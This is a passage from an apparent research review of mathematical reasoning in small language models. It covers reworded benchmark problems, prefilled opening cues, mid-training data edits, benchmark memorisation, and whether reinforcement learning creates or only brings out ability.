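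ContextMATH, the test set that Cao and colleagues built, does include some heavily trained small models. It has two new versions of each AIME problem. The first puts the problem into a story without making the mathematics harder. The second also hides some of the conditions behind small extra puzzles. For example, "25 indicator lights" might become a number of lights that can form exactly 300 different pairs. These are results for AIME 2024:

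| Model | Original | In a story | With hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5B | 28.3% | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 62.5% | 34.2% | 14.6% |
| R1 student, 14B | 67.5% | 47.1% | 35.4% |
| R1 student, 32B | 69.6% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model trained heavily on mathematics, scored within five points of the 14B student on the original problems but got less than half the student's score when some conditions were hidden. The gap also widened on AIME 2025, where the small model scored 50.4% to the student's 50.8% on the originals, but 11.2% to 25.8% with hidden conditions. The small model's skill seems to depend more than the student's on problems having the standard competition form.

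Size may not be the whole reason, since the two models had different training. The 7B and 14B OpenMath-Nemotron models are closer to a controlled comparison, with mixed results. Their original scores were nearly equal on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. With hidden conditions, the 14B model led by 12 points on AIME 2024, but the two tied on AIME 2025.

In about 80% of the cases where three large models solved an original problem but missed its reworded version, they misread the story and set up the wrong mathematics. Cao and colleagues also asked models only to extract the mathematical problem from the story. The 1.5B R1 student did this correctly 48% of the time, and the 32B student 70%.

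Training on story problems helps, and it helps larger models more. Fine-tuning on 50,000 story problems instead of the original versions raised accuracy on AIME 2024 with hidden conditions by 3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 11 for the 8B model and 14 for the 14B model. Further training on ordinary mathematics also helps with reworded problems, Cao and colleagues' figures suggest, although they conclude that it doesn't. AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B, which they list as a further-trained version of R1's 7B student, scored 48.8% on the story problems, up from 40.0%. That gain was less than half the 20 points it gained on the originals.

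### Knowledge and breadth

Outside mathematics, the small models differ a lot. Limite is the narrowest. When asked to explain photosynthesis in simple terms, it started describing how cells divide. Its developers intend it as a mathematical component for larger systems and gave it little training in following instructions. VibeThinker-3B was trained to follow instructions and scored 93.4% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, which is about as high as the largest models in its comparison. This suggests that a 3B model can reason well without losing basic usability.

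Factual knowledge is harder to fit into a small model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, VibeThinker-1.5B scored 46.7%, 25 points behind R1, although it beat R1 at mathematics. VibeThinker-3B reached 70.2%, close to R1's 71.5% but well behind newer large models such as DeepSeek V3.2, at 82.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 91.9%. VibeThinker-3B's method of checking claims added less than three points, as one would expect if the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

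Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning about checkable problems can be compressed into few parameters, while knowledge of the world needs many. The GPQA scores fit that idea, but size can't explain all of the gap. Qwen3.5-4B, which is barely larger than VibeThinker-3B, scored 76.2% on GPQA but did much worse than VibeThinker-3B on every mathematics test in the comparison. VibeThinker-3B therefore lacks some of this knowledge because of what its developers chose to train it on.

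## Base models: what a cue brings out and where it came from

The training methods described so far all change a model's weights, so it's hard to tell whether they add an ability or only bring one out. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the weights alone. They supplied the first one or two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest, a technique called prefilling.

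The chance of a particular response is the chance that the model starts that way, times the chance that it then continues that way:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Here x is the problem, c is the opening and y is the rest of the response. Prefilling fixes c, so it measures how well the model does after a given opening, even one the model would rarely produce itself. If the same two tokens help on hundreds of different problems, they can't contain the mathematics needed to solve them, so the ability must already be in the weights.

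### Finding a cue without an answer key

The search began with a pattern in 2,000 responses to MATH-500 problems from the 7B Olmo 3 base model. Half of the correct responses opened with a period and a blank line, compared with 14% of the wrong ones. (The prompt's last sentence had no period, and the model usually began by adding one.)

Wang and colleagues then looked for the best opening as follows:

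1. They took 30 training problems and listed 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was likely to write.
2. For each opening, the model wrote 16 continuations per problem, and a program extracted the final answers.
3. They planned to drop any opening that left far more responses without an answer than usual, though none did.
4. They chose the opening whose 16 answers agreed most, averaged over the problems.

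The measure of agreement was entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of responses giving each answer. For 16 responses, entropy is 0 bits if all the answers are the same, 1 bit if they split evenly between two, and 4 bits if they all differ. The method needs no answer key because correct attempts reach the same answer, while wrong ones usually reach different answers. It can fail if a model keeps making the same mistake.

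For the Olmo model, the winner was a period and a blank line followed by "Okay", with an average entropy of 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 without a cue. When Wang and colleagues checked 500 openings against the correct answers, this one ranked eighth and was 1.1 points behind the best. These are the model's scores, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, next to those of a version that the Allen Institute trained by RL directly from the base model:

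| Test | No cue | Cue | RL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |

For Qwen3-14B, the cue found by the search was "Alright" followed by a comma. This cue raised MATH-500 accuracy from 72% to 87%, and with it the model did about as well as an RL-trained version on both MATH-500 and AIME.

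Two tokens raised the Olmo model's scores at least as much as RL did on GSM8K and MATH-500, but only a little over half as much on AIME. Full post-training does much better than either. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which the Allen Institute also fine-tuned on long traces, scores 96.5% on MATH-500.

The cue mostly made the Olmo model more reliable. The model already solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts without the cue, compared with 95.4% with it. A majority vote over nine attempts without the cue matched a single attempt with it, but used 6.7 times as many tokens.

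### Longer answers that are worse

One test problem asks for the total number of students in a school where 834 students, two-thirds of the total, take music. When the response opened with a period, a new line and "Answer", the Olmo model wrote 1,002 and stopped. When it opened with "Okay", the model spent 335 tokens working through the fraction and got the correct answer, 1,251. Phrases that signal checking appeared in 97% of responses that opened with "Okay" but only 5% of those that opened with "To".

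The cue also made responses longer, from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700. To test whether length explained the gain, Wang and colleagues tried ten random openings. All ten produced longer responses than no cue, but accuracy stayed between 27% and 47%. The longest responses, averaging 11,500 tokens, followed the token "marginBottom", a term from web design, and 33% of them were correct.

Many of those extra tokens came from responses that reached the limit of 31,744 tokens before finishing. A third of the "marginBottom" responses did so, which accounts for most of their average length. About 12% of responses without a cue and 16% of those with "Okay" also reached the limit. Excluding them lowers the averages for these two groups to roughly 1,100 and 1,900 tokens, respectively. So although the cue brings out real checking, most of the resulting traces are much shorter than R1's.

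The cue also has to come early. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71% accuracy on MATH-500, but inserting it at the start of a later paragraph gave only 23% to 30%, below the 38% the model reached without the cue. By then the model has already begun a different kind of answer, and a single word doesn't make that answer careful.

Telling the model to be careful worked less well than the cue. An automated search with access to the correct answers selected the opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which reached 67.0%.

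### What RL does to the opening

If a good opening helps this much, RL may work partly by teaching the model to use it. Wang and colleagues trained both base models by RL for 300 steps. The probability that the model produced its cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for the Olmo model and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen3-14B. Given the same preceding text, the predictions of the base and RL versions differed most for the first two tokens and were largely the same after that.

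Swapping openings between the two Olmo versions gave a more direct test. The base model scored 77.7% on MATH-500 when it continued openings written by the RL model, slightly above the RL model's own 75.1%. The RL model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, close to the base model's 41.7%. Separately, Wang and colleagues edited one weight matrix in the last layer so that the base model would usually start with the cue. This recovered a similar gain and hardly affected the model's predictions on ordinary text.

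On MATH-500, then, RL mostly taught the Olmo model how to begin its response. On AIME 2024, RL must also have improved what came after the opening, because the released RL version scored 34.4% and the base model scored 23.3% with the same cue prefilled.

The way RL teaches a model to open its responses may not carry over to other prompts. A 32B Olmo model trained by RL scored 89.7% with the prompt used in its training, and the cue didn't improve its score. With a differently worded prompt, it scored 54.3%, and a cue raised that to 92.4%. A low score from a reasoning model can therefore mean that the prompt didn't trigger its reasoning.

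### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

The word "okay" improves Olmo 3's algebra, perhaps only because the model has learned what kind of text follows it. The word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the model's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the data and repeating part of the mid-training.

They started each run from the same model, as it stood at the end of pre-training, and trained it on 10 billion tokens. The first run used the original text. For the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. For the third, they also took short question-and-answer documents and changed the label "Question:" at the start of a paragraph to "Okay,". These are the MATH-500 scores, with each opening word placed after a period and a blank line:

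| Opening word | Original text | "Okay" renamed | "Okay" moved to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

After training on the original text, a model that had to begin with "Chicken" ignored a factorization problem and invented one about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, it solved the problem and checked the result. It still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in other contexts. In the third run, "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of answering the one in the prompt.

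The scores are low because these runs used only 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the full mid-training. Repeating the renaming with all 100 billion tokens gave 76.9% after "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for the unedited model at the same stage. Similar edits worked on SmolLM3, a 3B model from another developer.

Prompt instructions can get their effect the same way. When Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, the score with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%. The score with "Think step by step" was 14.9% after the same edit.

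### Whether mid-training taught the ability

The renaming explains why "Chicken" works as a cue, but not where the reasoning came from, because the traces stayed in the data under another name. Some of the ability seems to predate mid-training. Wang and colleagues report that "Okay" improved accuracy before that stage and still did so after mid-training on text from which they had removed the word. "Hmm" worked nearly as well as "Okay", although it opened only 13 of 148,607 traces. Perhaps people who write "hmm" on the web also tend to work carefully through what comes next.

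Training on more traces does improve accuracy, though. In the SmolLM3 experiments, Wang and colleagues raised the share of traces from 0.55% to 10% of the training text and kept the total at 2 billion tokens. Accuracy after "Okay" rose from 19.3% to 25.1%, and accuracy without a cue rose from 5.4% to 9.5%. At least half of the cued responses in the 10% run reached the 3,072-token limit, so the test may understate the benefit.

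A share of 10% is closer to Olmo's own mix, according to Wang and colleagues. A tenth of Olmo's mid-training would be about 10 billion tokens, more than 600 times the text in the 920 R1 traces that Hu and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Mid-training on that much reasoning text arguably already counts as reasoning training. If two tokens can then bring out the base model's reasoning, post-training wasn't necessary, but this doesn't show that ordinary language modeling alone produces long reasoning.

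Models without such data respond much less. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy stayed at or below 2% with the usual prompt, mostly because the model gave no usable answer. Worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 18.7%, and adding "Okay" then lowered it to 15.3%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes out solutions by default, gained only two or three points from the best openings.

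### Same size, different pre-training

Llama and Olmo differ in many ways, so a better test keeps the size and design fixed and changes mainly the pre-training. Ye and colleagues came close to this by fine-tuning the 32B versions of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, which share an architecture, on LIMO's 817 traces. Qwen2.5 was pre-trained on much better mathematical and programming text.

| Model after fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
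|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 10.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1% | 94.8% |

The paper doesn't give Qwen1.5's scores before fine-tuning, but even if it started at zero on AIME, it gained only 10 points, while Qwen2.5 gained 41. So having 32 billion parameters isn't enough for a model to gain much from fine-tuning on a few hundred traces. The two models also had different assistant training, which may explain part of the gap.

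Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a similar contrast between 3B-parameter models and then tried to remove it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with identical RL on the number game Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label four habits in the responses: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. The Qwen model showed all four before any RL, and much more often than the Llama model. A 70B Llama model showed them more often than the 3B one, but still rarely backtracked. Having more than 20 times as many parameters didn't make up for whatever the Qwen model had picked up in pre-training.

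RL can only strengthen habits that appear in successful attempts, so the researchers next tried teaching the Llama model the habits before RL, by fine-tuning it on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After the same RL, it performed about as well as the Qwen model. Traces with the right habits but wrong answers worked equally well, while empty traces and traces full of placeholder tokens left the Llama model at 30% to 35%.

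Those traces came from the game itself, so a last experiment used general mathematical web text. Gandhi and colleagues sorted documents by whether they contained the four habits, then had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite each document as a question, a line of thought and an answer, giving two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. After RL, the Llama model matched the Qwen model if it had first trained on the set with the habits, but not if it had trained on the other set.

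This is good evidence that the content of the training text matters when size is fixed. Both sets had the same format and amount of text, although documents with more checking may also contain different mathematics. It is less clear whether the text taught the habits or brought them out. Gandhi and colleagues describe the training as continued pre-training, but 8.3 million tokens is about the size of the small fine-tuning sets that other researchers cite as evidence for elicitation. They also tested the result only on Countdown, which requires almost no mathematical knowledge.

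### Reasoning traces with little or no pre-training

If fine-tuning on traces only brings out what pre-training put in, it should do nothing for a network that has had no pre-training. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested this in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, using the Qwen2.5 architecture at four sizes. They started fine-tuning from random weights, from weights pre-trained on 10 billion tokens of general text, or from Alibaba's own weights, pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens.

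Each model then trained on about 100 billion tokens of long traces. The mathematical set had 3.2 million solutions written by R1 and QwQ, and the programming set had 2.6 million. These are average scores on four competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two rounds of HMMT):

| Size | No pre-training | 10 billion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.7% | 18.8% | 38.8% |
| 3B | 24.9% | 30.1% | 45.9% |
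| 7B | 27.1% | 39.2% | 47.9% |
| 14B | 29.0% | 42.2% | 44.8% |

A 1.5B network trained only on mathematical traces solved a quarter of these problems and scored 74.4% on MATH-500. In programming, the 14B network without pre-training scored 51.0% on LiveCodeBench, against 60.3% with full pre-training. Training can therefore teach long reasoning to a model that didn't already have it.

This doesn't undermine the elicitation account of s1 or LIMO, because Hassid and colleagues used more than 6,000 times as much text as the 920 R1 traces contain. But it makes the mid-training of recent base models look more like teaching than elicitation. Solar Open's 850 billion tokens of reasoning text are several times what these networks needed to learn competition mathematics from scratch.

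Size made surprisingly little difference without pre-training or with full pre-training. The 14B model scored four points above the 1.5B one in the first case and six points above it in the second. After the short pre-training, the gap was 23 points. Hassid and colleagues suggest that a little general text mainly gives the network a better starting point and some basic language. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the short pre-training made the 1.5B model worse.

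The models also learned only narrow skills. Those trained on programming traces scored between 0.0% and 0.1% on MATH-500, and those trained on mathematical traces scored at most 0.4% on LiveCodeBench. This was true even with full pre-training, so Hassid and colleagues conclude that training on one domain doesn't produce general reasoning.

That conclusion is too strong for these scores. The 7B Qwen base model scored 4.2% on MATH-500 under strict marking, which required the answer in a box, and 61.8% under more lenient marking. A model that has just read 100 billion tokens of programming solutions may answer every question with a program, and strict marking would give it zero regardless of what it understood. Much lighter training on mathematical traces has improved programming in other experiments, including those by Ren and colleagues. The near-zero scores do show that enough training on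 a single subject can stop a model from giving usable answers in another.

Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics and programming contests suit their method because they require little knowledge of the world. A network with random weights couldn't have learned this way from RL, because it would never have produced a correct solution to reward.

### Benchmark problems in pre-training text

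Part of what looks like latent ability may be memory of the test. Qwen2.5 models produced much of the evidence for elicitation, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found strong signs that their pre-training text included standard benchmark problems. Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a problem's wording and counted how often it wrote the remaining 40% exactly:

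| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nobody can reliably guess the rest of a competition problem word for word from its first 60%, and the Qwen models could reproduce it only for tests that predate them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.0% on the newer LiveMathBench.

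Memorized problems can distort an elicitation experiment in either direction. If the untrained model already recalls the answers, its starting score is too high and training appears to add less. But if training or a cue helps the model recall a stored solution, the improvement can be mistaken for better reasoning. Wu and colleagues argue that this second effect explains why RL improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 even with random rewards. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. However, besides being new, those problems differ from MATH-500 in that they test only long calculations.

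Formatting also makes gains from RL harder to interpret. The official chat template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, and much of the model's apparent gain from RL only recovered that loss.

Qwen2.5's lead over Qwen1.5 may also come partly from having seen the test problems in training. Qwen1.5 came out within a few months of AIME 2024, so it had much less chance of seeing those problems online. If the 32B Qwen2.5 model had memorized six of the 30 problems, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B apparently had, that could account for up to 20 points of the 47-point AIME gap. The MATH-500 gap is even more doubtful.

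Memory of test problems can't explain all of the gains from small sets of traces. The student that Hu and colleagues trained also improved greatly on AIME 2025, which is newer than the student's base model, Qwen2.5. The base model may still have learned from similar older problems, but pre-training is supposed to provide that kind of learning.

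## Reinforcement learning: new ability or better selection

RL rewards a model only for solutions it writes itself, so the model must already have had some chance of producing each one. RL may therefore only make the model more reliable, by selecting good solutions from those it could already write. But thousands of small updates could build an ability the model lacked at the start.

### Base models with more attempts

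The best-known evidence for selection comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They compared base models with their RL versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts. An analysis of probabilities also suggested that the base models could already produce the RL versions' reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RL can achieve, while distillation can add new ways of reasoning. The student trained on 920 R1 traces fits the claim about distillation, since it did better on AIME 2024 with one attempt than its base model did with eight.

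Training can raise accuracy and still lower pass@k if it improves the model on some problems and worsens it on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises one to 90% but lowers the other to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model almost always solves both, while the RL version solves the second only 23% of the time, so its average pass@256 is 61%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the fall in pass@k this way.

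Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always took its most likely next token, but got right after RL. They then had the base model make 64 attempts at each problem. Its pass@1 was 23.5%, its pass@8 was 78%, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. These are easy school problems that the base model already solved about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability.

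Some of the gain from RL is only better formatting. Du and colleagues graded answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a strict scorer that required a particular answer format and a lenient one that didn't. A short RL run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within the margin of error. They got much the same effect without training by strengthening the internal signals that RL had amplified. Most of those signals mark operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas.

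Worked examples in the prompt can produce some of the improvement that RL does. In one test on GSM8K, examples raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, and RL raised it to 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

### Training thirteen parameters

If RL teaches a model new mathematics, the model has to store it in the parameters that training changes. Even a rank-1 LoRA on a 32B model trains about ten million parameters, enough to store a lot of new material. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13, too few to store much.

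Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest directions in each weight matrix and combines them using fixed random matrices. Training sets only how much of each random combination to add, and many weight matrices share the same trained numbers. Thirteen numbers take up only 26 bytes, about as much as five short words. These are the results of RL on hard competition-style problems, with the average taken over six mathematics tests:

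| Qwen2.5 model | Numbers trained | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct | None | 55.0% | 2.1% | 32.7% | – |
| 3B-Instruct | 16 | 64.0% | 3.0% | 37.1% | 29% |
| 3B-Instruct | 504 | 66.6% | 16.7% | 46.1% | 88% |
| 3B-Instruct | 3.1 billion (all) | 69.0% | 15.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 7B-Instruct | None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% | – |
| 7B-Instruct | 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% | 66% |
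| 7B-Instruct | 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% | 87% |
| 7B-Instruct | 7.6 billion (all) | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 100% |

Training 196 parameters gave the 7B model as large a share of the full gain as training 504 gave the 3B model. Morris and colleagues found the same trend on GSM8K, where larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full training. A larger model should need fewer trained parameters if training only has to bring out what the model already contains.

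Pre-training may matter as much as model size. With 100 trained parameters, a 3B Llama model reached 60% on GSM8K and a 3B Qwen model reached 74%. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same score, though the two families also differ in architecture.

Supervised fine-tuning worked much less well than RL at this scale. With 13 trained parameters, the 7B Qwen model reached 91% on GSM8K after RL but only 83% after fine-tuning on worked solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the model fit every token in a solution, including irrelevant wording, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. They also suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, for example toward longer answers.

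Morris and colleagues raised a 7B model's score on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. That is too little space to hold much mathematics, so the result is strong evidence for elicitation, but the size of the gain is uncertain. They say the model started at 76%, while their results table lists its starting score as 88.2%. The gain is 15 points from the first baseline and less than 4 from the second.

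These runs also didn't produce long traces, because answers were limited to 3,072 tokens. Tiny updates fell well short of full RL on AIME 2024, where full RL helped most. Full RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 13.3% to 40.0%, while training only 392 parameters raised it to 26.7%.

### Random and wrong rewards

Another way to test for elicitation is to train with a reward unrelated to correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, RL with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

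Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers. Both kinds of reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The instruction-tuned version of the same model gained very little, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually got worse. These rewards may therefore have recovered something that ordinary post-training also supplies.

Random rewards can reinforce a model's existing habits even though they can't favor correct solutions. RL software usually limits how far one update can change a token's probability, often to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, but a token at 0.9 can't reach its limit, which would be 1.08. This difference may push the model toward what it already prefers, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in program code.

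Memorization is another possible explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards switch Qwen2.5 models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers, which would explain why the gains fade on a newer exam. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes contamination because its RL training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But Wu and colleagues found memorized test problems, which clean RL training problems don't rule out.

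Memorized answers can't fully explain the effect if it also occurs without real questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes RL on strings of random tokens, with a coin toss deciding each reward. One version put an instruction to solve the math problem and show the reasoning before the random tokens, and the other used the tokens alone. Accuracy differed sharply between the two versions for an OLMo 2 model, and the same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the random tokens nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the instruction must have brought out behavior that the models already had.

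### Borrowing the RL model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which changes in a model's answers produce the gain from RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RL alone and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and up to 8,192 tokens per attempt. RL raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%. Answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500, and "Wait" appeared an average of 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3.

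Researchers then tried to reproduce the gain from RL with power sampling, which changes how the base model generates text. If RL only makes the base model's most probable responses more common, power sampling should work about as well. It raises the probability of each whole response to a power, here the fourth, so a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. A program approximates this by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and usually keeping the more probable version.

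Power sampling improved three base models by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500, where RL gained about 13. It gave no consistent gain on AIME. Compared with ordinary sampling, it lowered the 4B model's score from 10.0% to 9.6% on AIME 2024 and raised it from 9.6% to 13.8% on AIME 2025. But always taking the most likely token gave 13.3% on AIME 2025, and an 8B model did worse with power sampling on both exams. The share of answers that never reached a result also rose from 12% to 22%.

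This rules out only one kind of selection. Power sampling favors responses that the base model is likely to write, while RL favors correct ones. These often differ on hard problems, where a model's most likely answer is often wrong.

Zhang and colleagues had much more success by borrowing a few tokens from the RL model:

1. The base model and the RL model read the same text so far.
2. A program compares the token that each ranks first.
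3. If the two tokens differ, the program writes the RL model's choice.
4. If they agree, the base model samples the next token in the usual way.

The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, so the base model still wrote the other 96% of the text. These are the results on the 120 problems:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, "Wait" forced by a rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |
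| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| RL model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

Borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, they recovered 87% to 107% for three model pairs, including one from the Llama family.

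The RL model almost always opened with "Alright", and forcing that word recovered 35% of the gain from RL. For the Olmo model on MATH-500, a similar cue did about as well as RL, so openings seem to matter less on harder problems. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points, more than the opening did.

Few of those later tokens look like reasoning habits. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or words such as "Wait". In one answer, the replacement "Wait" came just after the model gave a total of 809, and the model then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

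The position of such a word matters a lot. Forcing "Wait" by a fixed rule more than halved the base model's accuracy, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. The base model's uncertainty was a good predictor of where RL had changed its predictions most, but knowing where to intervene didn't help without the RL model's choice of token.

Replacing four percent of the tokens is also a substantial intervention, because an average answer contained about 250 replacements and each one affected everything after it. That many replacements could supply reasoning the base model lacked, as well as make it more careful. The experiment shows that the gain comes from a small share of tokens, but not that the base model needed only a little help.

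### What pass@k can measure

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison by Yue and colleagues, with at least 256 attempts per problem:

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
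| Qwen3-8B | RL | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Borrowed tokens | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

An RL model's own pass@256 can understate the value of what it learned, perhaps because RL also made its answers less varied, so the base models' catching up doesn't necessarily mean, as it is usually taken to, that RL added no ability. The 4B base model solved 67.5% of the problems with tokens borrowed from the RL model, 6.1 points more than the RL model alone (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Mixing whole answers from the two models gave only 61.5%. The improvement over the base model alone is less certain (interval −0.3 to 10.7), and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created solutions the base model could never reach.

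Lucky guesses can also raise the curves. With 256 attempts, random guessing would find an AIME answer 23% of the time, and a model that can narrow the range would do better. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers and the RL model 8.0, so the base model had more chances to be right by luck. The combination with borrowed tokens gave 8.8, so luck could account for part of its lead over the RL model as well.

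Even a sound solution isn't much use if the model rarely finds it. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 690 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, or more than two million tokens at the base model's average length. Someone must then pick out the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. On AIME 2024, the 4B base model solved 11 of the 30 problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the RL model solved 12. But the most common answer was right on only 5 problems for the base model and 8 for the RL model. Rare successes are more useful in programming or formal proof, where a computer can check every attempt.

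Failures are just as hard to interpret. If a model fails 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A language model also gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so no number of failures proves that it can't write a solution. Whether a base model counts as able to solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows.

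### Longer training

Many of these RL runs were short. Zhang and colleagues used a 4B model checkpoint from step 460, while R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps and gained over 60 points on AIME 2024. Results from short runs may not apply to longer runs with gains that large.

Du and colleagues found that a short training run can appear finished when the model can still improve. Their 1.5B model stopped improving because the training schedule had reduced the size of its updates. When they continued training for 2,000 steps with a constant update size, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98% of answers used the required format. About 86% of the change in internal signals had happened in the first 50 steps, so the model learned the format before its answers improved.

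They call the later improvement a genuine gain in reasoning. But the 11-point gain seems to be measured from the untrained model, since only 10.8% of the starting model's answers had the right format, so it includes more than the effect of the extra steps. The gain is also in single-attempt accuracy, which better selection could explain. They cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) for the stronger claim that prolonged RL expands the range of problems a model can solve.

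### Combining simple skills

The clearest argument for new ability is that small improvements multiply. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this with made-up algebraic systems. In one, three-letter codes add position by position and wrap around after Z, so combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with RL for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

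The base models never solved some of the chains in 128 attempts. After RL, the models solved 22.6% of these chains at least once in eight attempts, and their average success rate on the chains they solved was about 60%.

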